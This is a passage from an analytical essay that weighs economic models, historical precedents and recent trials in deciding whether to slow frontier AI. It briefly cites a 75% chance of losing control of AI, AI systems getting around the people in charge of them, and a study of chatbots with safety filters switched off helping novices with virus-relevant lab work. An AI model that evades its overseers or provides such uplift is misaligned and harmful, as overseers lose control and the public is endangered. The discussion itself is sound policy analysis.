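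If the dangerous period lasts 50 years and the risk of extinction is 1% a year, the total risk is about 39%. If people develop the same technologies twice as fast, the period lasts 25 years and the total risk falls to about 22%. If they stop halfway, the annual risk continues indefinitely and extinction eventually becomes almost certain.

The third step depends on the future being safer, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that wealth can make it so. As people get richer, each extra purchase adds less to their wellbeing and their future is worth more to them, so they give up more consumption to protect it. The yearly risk therefore rises at first and later falls, as pollution does in some models of economic development. In their main model, humanity can survive indefinitely only if *γ* is above 1. The assumption that makes Jones cautious about AI thus implies here that growth eventually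 lowers the risk, because rich people would rather buy safety than more goods.

The benefit of faster technological progress can be modest. In one simulation, existential risk is 0.1% a year now and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

The argument is harder to apply to AI because it assumes that everything relevant to safety speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology accelerates but safety improves on a fixed schedule, and the chance of survival falls to zero. AI could produce a milder version of this problem if it sped up cyberattacks more than defences, or sped up research while legislatures kept their usual pace. The wealth effect also depends on people staying in charge long enough to spend their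 new wealth on safety.

Transition risk weakens the case further. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, developing them sooner brings the danger sooner without changing the total. If developing several at once is more dangerous than developing them one by one, going faster adds to the total. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage from the same version, quoted in 2PML's *Strategy* (2026), this rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. But a positive rate could be 2% a year or 20%. The result is therefore a strong reason not to stop technological development permanently, but a much weaker reason not to slow frontier AI for a few years while the rest of the economy grows.

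### Waiting to find out

People can also go slowly because they don't yet know how dangerous a technology is. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied this in "Regulating Transformative Technologies" (2023). According to Jones, they found that it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large benefits and large costs if people can't fully undo the costs.

A simple example shows why irreversibility matters. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of bringing a gain of 10 a year and a 20% chance of bringing a loss of 30 a year, and people will find out which after one year. On average it is worth 2 a year, so adopting it now and permanently is worth 20 over ten years. Waiting a year and adopting it only if it turns out to be beneficial is worth 72. If people could abandon the technology after learning it was harmful, adopting it at once would be worth 74, so they would have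 no reason to wait.

A hospital can switch off a faulty diagnostic program, but nobody can recall a powerful model after its files have leaked. Most uses of AI fall between these extremes. Gradual adoption is a compromise that lets people get some of the benefits while limiting how much permanent damage they can do before they know more.

Wider use can also teach us about a system, because some faults appear only when many people use it. Others take years to appear however many people use it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad, and it can't scale the technology back down. Both scaling up and waiting reveal more about the technology, but scaling up may do lasting harm and waiting postpones any benefits.

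The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more eager to build, either because it doesn't bear all the harm of failure or because it gets an unusually large share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or exactly how eager it is. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that does best in the worst case, across everything the firm might know and want.

They prove that this policy is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology given its own information, then forbids the firm to go faster. The firm may go slower without penalty. For instance, a regulator might let AI agents control 5% of a power grid this year and raise the limit to 20% next year if they cause no serious faults.

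The regulator can leave a slow firm alone because the firm is more eager than society. If the firm holds back anyway, it probably knows something worrying or wants to wait for news, and its caution also benefits everyone else. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only such policy that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. A tax that applied below the limit could make the firm stop too early, and the regulator would then want to change the tax.

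The result still holds if waiting gives researchers time to make the technology safer. That supports Amodei's general idea of pacing, but not his specific wait of 60 to 90 days between models, because the theorem doesn't determine what the limit should be. A regulator who starts out too optimistic will set the limit too high. The model also has only one firm, so it doesn't cover a foreign rival that ignores the limit.

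### Promising both safety and a deadline

Because of that rival, many supporters of pacing want to limit delay as well as danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks when a regulator can promise to limit both. Gan models an AI lab that divides its growing computing power among customers, research to make AI more capable, and research to make it safer. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger of every later model.

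He takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the lab needs 18 months to get from an AI that can fully automate software engineering to one that beats top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI along the way. The regulator promises that the combined danger from three leading companies will never exceed about 4.9% a month, and that no new capability will arrive more than 12 months late.

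Gan then works out how productive safety research has to be:

1. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows.
2. Researchers must therefore cut the danger in half nearly six times.
3. If safety research works as well as the scenario assumes, and gets all of the lab's computing power, this takes at least 17.2 months.
4. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12.
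5. So nobody can keep both promises if safety research is less than about 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

Passing this test isn't enough, because a lab that spends everything on safety never builds the final system. Gan therefore proposes "learn-then-replay", in which the lab spends a year on nothing but safety research and then follows its original development path, a year late. Its computing power will have quadrupled by then, so it can repeat the original research with 12.5% of that power instead of 50% and devote the rest to safety. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

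This leaves the lab's customers without service for 30 months, and they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, they lose only 4.1% in a version with 7.5 months of learning.

Gan also compares pausing early with pausing late. In the main scenario, a one-year pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety research, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later pause does better. Bostrom's 2026 model instead favours a pause after AGI exists. Gan finds that waiting can help if better models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless later. The best pause then starts after about nine months, but it lowers the risk only slightly, to 27% from the 30% left by pausing at the start.

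A pause can also come too late. If the lab keeps using its usual share of computing power for safety research, a pause that begins after about month 16 raises the total risk. The existing system is already dangerous by then, and little development remains for the new safety knowledge to make safer.

Gan infers how productive safety research is from the AI Futures Project's judgment that stricter safety rules would lower the risk from 75% to about 40%, and he assumes those rules work like a one-year pause. Many AI researchers put the risk far below 75%, but he finds that a lower figure doesn't change how productive safety research must be, as long as the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion. A bigger weakness is that his model has computing power growing throughout the pause. If a pause scared off investors, as wolajacy fears, the lab would have less to spare for safety when it resumed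 development.

The assumptions below do the most to push each model towards speed or delay.

| Model or argument | Towards speed | Towards delay |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's astronomical waste | The far future counts for much less than the present, or a pause creates new existential risks | The far future counts fully, and delay lowers existential risk even slightly |
| The reply about AI successors | An AI-run future would be at least as good as a human one | AI systems might have no welfare or bad aims, or human survival matters in itself |
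| Jones | Extra consumption keeps much of its value, or AI makes people live longer | Extra consumption soon loses its value and AI doesn't extend life, or waiting makes AI safer |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | The danger comes from time spent at risky levels of technology, and richer people buy more safety | The danger comes from developing many things at once, or safety doesn't speed up with everything else |
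| Acemoglu and Lensman, as Jones describes them | People can undo the harm | People can't fully undo the harm |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | People learn mainly by using the technology, and early results are good | People learn mainly by waiting, or need time to reduce the harm |
| Gan | A rival is close behind, or safety research achieves little | Safety research is productive, and early discoveries still protect later models |

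## What the history of technology shows

The models of timing depend on guesses about how much good AI will do and how much harm a delay would cause. For older technologies, people have measured some of these effects. Optimists point to large gains in health and income and to cases in which people died because of caution, while critics cite products that kept killing people for decades after the first warnings.

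### The record of progress

*Enlightenment Now*, by the psychologist Steven Pinker, and *Factfulness*, by the Swedish physician Hans Rosling, made the optimists' case to a wide audience in 2018. Rosling thought people badly underestimate how much life has improved. In 2017 his foundation gave a twelve-question multiple-choice quiz on global trends to about 12,000 people in 14 countries. They got two right on average, fewer than the four expected from random guessing.

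Global life expectancy rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*. This is how long a newborn would live if death rates at every age stayed as they were that year. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) puts deaths of children under five at 4.9 million in 2024, less than half the number in 2000. The share of people in extreme poverty, living on less than $3 a day, fell from around 60% in 1950 to about 10% now, according to Mahler's *Extreme Poverty* (2026). The World Bank counts 811 million people in extreme poverty in 2026, down from about 2.3 billion in 1990, while the United Nations' *No poverty* gives 826 million.

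The oldest poverty figures are rough because few countries ran household surveys in the 1950s, so researchers have to extrapolate from economic growth. Progress has also slowed. Since 2015, the decline in child mortality has slowed by more than 60%. Mahler calculates that if countries stay on their current paths, the extreme poverty rate will rise to about 15% by 2050, partly because the poorest populations are growing fastest.

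### Inventions and institutions

These gains don't show how much technology contributed to them. Our World in Data's *Child deaths, LGBT+ rights, electric vehicle sales, stopping aspiring autocrats, and more* (2026) points out that child mortality differs so much between countries that people must already know how to prevent most child deaths. Life expectancy is 64 years in Africa and 75 to 80 on the other continents, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy in Africa is lower than on other continents*. Much of that gap comes from poor access to health care that already exists elsewhere.

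Still, vaccines had to be invented before institutions could distribute them. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston found that people in the 1960s lived much longer than people in equally rich countries had in the 1930s. He attributed 75% to 90% of the world's gain in life expectancy between those decades to something other than rising incomes. That could include both medical knowledge and the public health campaigns that spread it, so his result doesn't separate the effect of technology from that of institutions.

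Institutions seem to matter even more for poverty. Mahler identifies 43 countries that are not on course to reduce extreme poverty to 10% by 2050. All but ten suffer from conflict, poor economic management or high corruption. Poverty can cause these problems as well as result from them, so the overlap is only suggestive. Korea is better evidence, because its two halves shared a language, a history and much the same technology when they split in 1945, and only the South became rich.

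This doesn't refute Danaher's technology premise. But most of these children could be saved without a new discovery, so an optimist who expects AI to end child deaths has to explain how it would improve delivery.

### Sixty years of slow wages

Workers may also wait a long time for their share. In *Engels’ pause*, Allen (2009) found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages began to catch up over the next 60 years, rising by 123% while output per worker rose by 90%.

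Allen explains the two periods with a model of the whole economy:

1. New machines and growing cities needed more capital, including housing, and extra labour could not easily take its place.
2. Capital was scarce, so the rate of profit doubled and labour's share of national income fell.
3. Owners saved and invested part of their profits.
4. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages rose along with productivity.

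Population growth made wages lag for longer, because so much investment went into equipping and housing new workers. When Allen removes population growth from his simulation, wages hardly lag at all.

*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) used newer data and found a much smaller gap. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by about 16% and real wages by about 12%. Labour's share of national income barely changed, because wages kept up with the prices of what Britain produced. Workers gained less than this suggests, since the prices of cotton goods and other exports were falling faster than the prices of what workers bought. Crafts concludes that the period is not an example of labour-saving technology seriously reducing labour's share. On both accounts, though, most workers saw little improvement for two generations.

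The recovery in wages is the hardest part of this history to apply to AI. In Allen's model, investment eventually raises wages because the new machines need people to work with them. If AI can do the work by itself, building more of it won't necessarily make workers more valuable, and wages might not catch up even after 60 years.

### What holding back has cost

Some of the best measurements of the cost of precaution come from nuclear power. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima plant in March 2011, Germany closed ten of its seventeen reactors by 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a machine-learning model on power plant data to estimate what each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power. They estimated that the extra air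 pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year and that the total cost to society was about $12 billion a year. They valued the avoided nuclear accidents and waste at about $0.2 billion a year, or $2 billion if they assumed those risks were ten times as costly.

The economists estimated these deaths by multiplying estimated pollution by estimates of how deadly it is. A second method, using air monitors near the plants, gave only about half as much damage from deaths. In *Out of phase*, Deschenes (2022) gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year for the final version of the study and acknowledges that the benefits of closing reactors are hard to measure.

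Japan shut down all its nuclear reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima accident and replaced their output with imported fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices by as much as 38% in some regions. In *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) linked deaths in Japan to the higher cost of heating. Prices rose at different times and by different amounts, depending partly on how much nuclear power each region had used, so the economists could compare how deadly cold weather was at different prices. They estimate that higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. Scaled up to the whole country, the estimate is more than 4,500 deaths, compared with a projected 130 from radiation.

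The national figure depends on the assumption that small towns responded like big cities, and only 28% of the population lives in the cities studied. The comparison with radiation also leaves out the more than 2,000 deaths that officials have linked to the evacuation. More importantly, 130 is the projected death toll of an accident that had already happened. The benefit of closing the other reactors was that it might have prevented future accidents, which neither country's death records can show.

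In both countries people died because they fell back on something worse. A pause in training new AI would leave existing models running, so its main harm would be the benefits that people never received. Golden Rice is a closer comparison. Scientists engineered it to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, because vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because approval of the rice was delayed. They combined projections of how much disease the rice would prevent with a model of how regulators decide when to approve a technology under uncertainty.

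Their estimate treats the rice as available from the early 2000s. The first version contained very little beta-carotene, and a version with much more appeared only in 2005. Breeders then had trouble getting good yields from the strain they had chosen and had to switch to another. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argue that these problems, not activists, caused most of the delay. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, but a court withdrew the approval in 2024 over safety concerns. Precaution therefore explains some of the lost years, but anyone estimating the harm from delaying AI may make the same mistake if they assume that its cures would otherwise arrive on time.

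### Warnings that people ignored

*Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, collects cases of the opposite kind. In 1898 a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain banned the last common type in 1999. The Netherlands adopted its ban in 1993. The first volume cites a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, when the link to the cancer mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have spared the country about 34,000 victims.

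The pause in leaded petrol sales in the 1920s was too short. In 1924 five workers died after making the lead additive at a refinery in New Jersey, and the manufacturer suspended sales the following year. A committee of experts spent about seven months on the question, examined some 250 people and found no good reason for a ban. It asked for longer studies, but the government left most of the later research to the industry. Sales resumed in 1926, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Lead does much of its damage slowly, to children's brains, so a short study of adults was unlikely to find it. A brief AI pause could likewise miss faults that take years to appear.

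The Agency mostly chose cases in which the warnings proved right, so its collection can't show how often warnings are right. The second volume partly addresses this. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms, and judged that only four were. Many of the others were real risks or still unsettled. Their finding is a good reason to distrust lists of supposed false alarms, but their review leaves out the warnings that everyone has forgotten because nothing came of them.

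### When restraint worked

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers. Scientists advising the UN expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. The phase-out was easier because only a few companies made CFCs and they could sell substitutes. Aguirre's AI tools would likewise have to be good enough substitutes for AGI.

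In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and as far as anyone knows, everyone complied. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that became stricter as the risk rose. By 1982 patients could buy insulin made by modified bacteria. The moratorium did little harm, but it may not have prevented much either, since most of the experiments turned out to be safer than Berg had feared. It also involved a small field that depended on public money, whereas frontier AI companies face pressure from investors and rivals to keep going.

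Dozens of countries banned cloning human babies after Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, and nobody has shown credible evidence of a cloned child. Scientists have cloned monkeys, so cloning a human is probably possible. But Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a cloned baby would bring its makers little money and no military advantage. The case refutes the idea that people do everything they can do, but it is a poor test of the inevitability argument, which concerns technologies that offer an overwhelming advantage.

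### Whether AI is one more technology

Optimists who apply this history to AI can point to many failed predictions. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, just as new varieties of wheat and rice were raising harvests. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it. Some optimists add that people who support technology in general can't treat AI as a small exception, because if it comes to drive most economic growth, pausing it now would be like pausing electricity in 1880.

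People restrained electricity without stopping it. In 1889, after overhead wires had killed several people, New York sent crews to cut down dangerous ones, and electrification continued. The city could learn from such accidents because a bad wire kills only a few people, and the survivors can fix the others. Earlier machines also couldn't copy themselves or work out how to get around the people in charge of them. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI will spread slowly, which would give people time to learn from accidents, so a reader who finds their forecast convincing has less reason to want a pause. Someone who expects AI to improve itself within a few years can't rely on the same history.

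What history suggests about AI depends on which past events one compares it with. Most inventions have turned out well. If superintelligence is more like the arrival of a more capable group of agents, the precedents include what Europeans did to the peoples of the Americas and what humans have done to other large animals. Some optimists accept this comparison and argue that farming, too, ended the world that hunter-gatherers knew. That is true, but it doesn't help their case much, because many of the people farmers displaced never enjoyed the results.

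### What survivors can't observe

Humanity's survival so far doesn't show that technology is safe, because no one would be left to record an extinction. Suppose 1,000 planets each develop ten technologies, and each technology has a 10% chance of killing everyone on its planet. People would survive on about 350 planets. Historians on each of them would find that none of the ten technologies had caused extinction, even though the chance that at least one would was about 65%.

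Philosophers disagree about whether survivors can learn anything from their survival. Suppose the technologies are harmless on half of the planets and carry the 10% risk on the other half. All 500 safe planets survive, along with about 174 dangerous ones, so 74% of the surviving planets are safe. A survivor who treats her planet as a random pick from the surviving planets can raise her confidence that it is safe from 50% to 74%. Other philosophers reply that she could only have observed survival, so observing it shouldn't change her confidence.

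The record would be short even without this problem. If people had developed 100 technologies that each had a 3% chance of causing extinction, they would have had about a 5% chance of surviving them all. Hardly any technology before nuclear weapons could have killed everyone, so the relevant sample is much smaller than 100.

Near misses are better evidence because people survive to report them. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov reportedly refused to let his submarine fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships. People can count such incidents and check whether they are becoming rarer. For AI, that means studying events like the attack on Hugging Face rather than taking much comfort from humanity's survival so far.

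### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom gave this worry a general form in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Drawing many white balls doesn't prove that the urn contains no black ones, and people can't easily put a ball back. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make, but physicists couldn't have known that until they had done the physics.

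His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The world is vulnerable, in his view, because three things are true of it:

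1. Governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns.
2. Countries can't reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate.
3. People's motives vary so much that some would cause great destruction even at a cost to themselves.

Bostrom claims only that nobody should dismiss the hypothesis, not that it is true. If it is true, he thinks the world may need effective global governance and far better preventive policing. His extreme example is a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear so that AI and officials could spot anyone building a weapon.

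One reply is that the urn leaves out inventions that protect people from other inventions. The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can't foresee most dangers and can deal with them only by continuing to create knowledge. A civilization that had stopped inventing in 1900 could not detect or deflect an approaching asteroid. This is a convincing argument against stopping technology altogether, but it is less convincing about Bostrom's homemade bomb, because the defence would have to exist before the first angry person built the bomb.

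Critics also object that surveillance could be worse than the danger it is meant to prevent, and Bostrom himself lists permanent tyranny among its risks. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because no number of safe inventions would refute a claim about what will happen "at some point". It is therefore a stronger argument for checking dangerous technologies one at a time than for building the surveillance now. Superintelligence might be a black ball, or it might help people defend themselves against one, and we can't tell which from the colours of the earlier balls.

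## What trials and observation of AI in use show

Researchers can measure what existing AI does, but they can't run experiments on superintelligence. Most optimists expect AI to speed up discovery, the discoveries to reach people, and people to live better as a result. The evidence is strongest for the first step, weaker for the second, and weakest for the third.

### Discoveries and how people checked them

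Mathematics offers the clearest cases, because other people can check a result by working through it, without an experiment. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes programs and improves them by trial and error, had found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The 1969 method it improved on needs 49.

The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge developed with Claude is a much bigger advance. To accept it, mathematicians only have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the hypothesis. But we can't infer from one proof how much faster mathematics is now advancing, because nobody knows how long people would have taken without AI.

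In biology, an AI system's answer is usually only a suggestion until someone tests it in a laboratory. In early 2025 José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked Google's "AI co-scientist" how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days, its top suggestion was that the DNA borrows tails from different viruses. The team had spent years reaching the same answer and had confirmed it in experiments, but had not yet published it. However, *New Scientist* pointed out that the system had been given a 2023 paper by the team containing an important part of the idea. The co-scientist saved less work than the headlines suggested, though it still picked the right idea from many possible ones.

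### Drugs that AI helped to find

Insilico Medicine developed rentosertib to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. The company used AI to identify a protein to target and then to design a molecule to block it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, it took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate.

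New drugs normally go through three phases of trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it on many more patients. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes an early phase 2 trial in China of rentosertib, an AI-designed drug, which randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Buntz (2025), in *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, reports an average gain of 98.4 millilitres in lung function. MedPath's *AI-Discovered Drug Rentosertib Shows Promising Phase IIa Results* adds that this gain was at the highest dose and that patients on the placebo lost 20.3 millilitres. Each group had only about 18 people, so chance could explain some of the difference. The trial was also too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

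Insilico announced the drug candidate rentosertib in early 2021. It gave the drug to its first phase 3 patient in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), a software consultancy for the drug industry. Testing is still under way and has already taken more than three times as long as discovery, which took 18 months.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has much stronger evidence. In two phase 3 trials covered in Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026), 61% and 52% of patients on zasocitinib had improved by at least 90% after 16 weeks, compared with 4% to 5% on a placebo and 16% to 17% on an older pill. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that in a further trial, more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate for its rival Sotyktu.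 Takeda, which owns the drug, expects American regulators to decide on it in early 2027.

It is less clear how much AI contributed to this success. Zasocitinib's inventors relied heavily on software that simulates the physics of molecules, and Sotyktu already targeted the same protein. The trials show that computers can help chemists design a better molecule for a known target, but not that AI found a new way to treat the disease.

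No drug that AI discovered or designed had full American approval by October 2026. IntuitionLabs cites a 2024 analysis in which 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase 1 but only about 40% in phase 2, which is close to the usual rate for the industry. So AI may be better at designing molecules that people can safely take than at working out which ones will treat a disease. The phase 2 rate is not yet evidence of the highly effective drugs that Amodei thinks would shorten trials, though most of the molecules came from older AI.

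Faster discovery also has a limited effect if the later stages take as long as before. *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*, a post about Insilico's work, puts the usual development time at more than ten years. Suppose a drug takes 12 years, including four and a half to find a candidate. Cutting the search to 18 months would bring the drug to patients after nine years. Researchers could test more drugs at once, but they can't learn in six months whether a drug prevents deaths over five years. Regulators sometimes approve drugs based on earlier signs, such as shrinking tumours, but some of those drugs turn out not to help people live longer.

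### Screening and clinics

AI can also help patients without discovering anything new. Swedish radiologists tested it on mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. Two radiologists normally read each scan. In the trial, they used AI to choose whether one or two should read it and to help them find cancers. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to this method or the normal one between April 2021 and December 2022.

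*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) reports the trial's main results. Jessie Gommers and her colleagues counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cancers compared with 93, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The trial tested whether AI-supported screening would do worse by more than a margin set in advance, and it didn't. Earlier results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers without more false alarms, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

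This trial is some of the best evidence that AI can improve health care, but it doesn't show that AI saved lives. Screening with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the 76 extra cancers might therefore have been found at a later screening anyway, or never have caused harm. Finding out whether fewer women die would take many more years. The benefit also depends on having radiologists, surgeons and treatments available. The AI in this trial does only one job, so the result supports Aguirre's case for AI tools as much as the case for AGI.

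A trial in Kenya tested a more general system where doctors are scarce. At 16 clinics run by Penda Health, most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training. AI Consult used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes and warn them about possible mistakes. Michigan Public (2026) quotes one clinician, Njeri, who says the tool led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist then confirmed the diagnosis.

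In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

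Experts who reviewed the notes were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI. An earlier study at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), also found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But better notes don't always mean better care, and the officers often didn't follow good advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 cases in which the tool gave its most serious warning. They considered 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers followed it fully in only about 20% of cases.

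The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit, because most patients recover anyway. If AI reduced failures from 2% to 1.8%, a simple trial would need nearly 150,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Epocrates, a reference service for doctors, also estimates that detecting modest gains would take more than 100,000 patients. Such gains could still be worthwhile, since the model costs only about four cents per patient. Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which would put the cost of AI use at about $8 per failure prevented, excluding setup and staff training.

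### From code to software that people use

Software doesn't need a clinical trial, so AI's gains there might reach people sooner. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows how much each developer's output grew after they adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

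| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Released versions of software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a "weak link" model, in which people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. They estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both contribute equally to a stage of production and human effort stays fixed, ten times as much code would raise that stage's output by only about 26%, and unlimited code would add almost nothing more.

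More software doesn't necessarily make people better off. In four large app marketplaces, the economists found more new apps but no increase in how much people used them. The new apps might be poor, or people might need more time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use. It also isn't a randomised trial, so developers may have adopted AI just as they were becoming busier for other reasons, though the economists checked and found no sign of this before adoption.

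Randomised trials of AI coding tools are getting harder to run. In 2025 METR found that AI made experienced developers 19% slower. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. That probably made AI look less helpful than it is, and METR considers the new results unreliable. It thinks developers probably gain more from AI now than they did in early 2025.

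### Well-being and independence

People also use AI for company, but using it more doesn't clearly make their lives better. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

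By the end of the study, people were slightly less lonely on average but spent slightly less time with others. Everyone used a chatbot, so there was no group without one for comparison, and the season or something else could have caused both changes. Voice users were a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users, but this advantage faded with heavier use. People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. However, the researchers didn't assign how long people used it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use.

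In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) spent about a year following users of Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters. People who kept using it heavily spent less time with others in person and had slightly lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. Because that survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time, the findings are consistent with chatbots replacing friends, but also with people turning to chatbots because they see their friends less.

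There is better evidence that AI can leave people less able to manage on their own. In a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues gave some of them a GPT-4 chatbot for mathematics practice. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but in an exam without the chatbot they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI. Skilled workers may have the same problem. At four Polish clinics, doctors who had become used to AI in colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations without it, down from 28.4% before the clinics introduced AI. The Polish study wasn't randomised, but both results matter for plans that rely on people to catch AI's mistakes.

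### Help for people who might do harm

The gap between a good answer and a practical result can also protect people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners do the kind of laboratory work that could be misused to make viruses. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading chatbots with some safety filters switched off.

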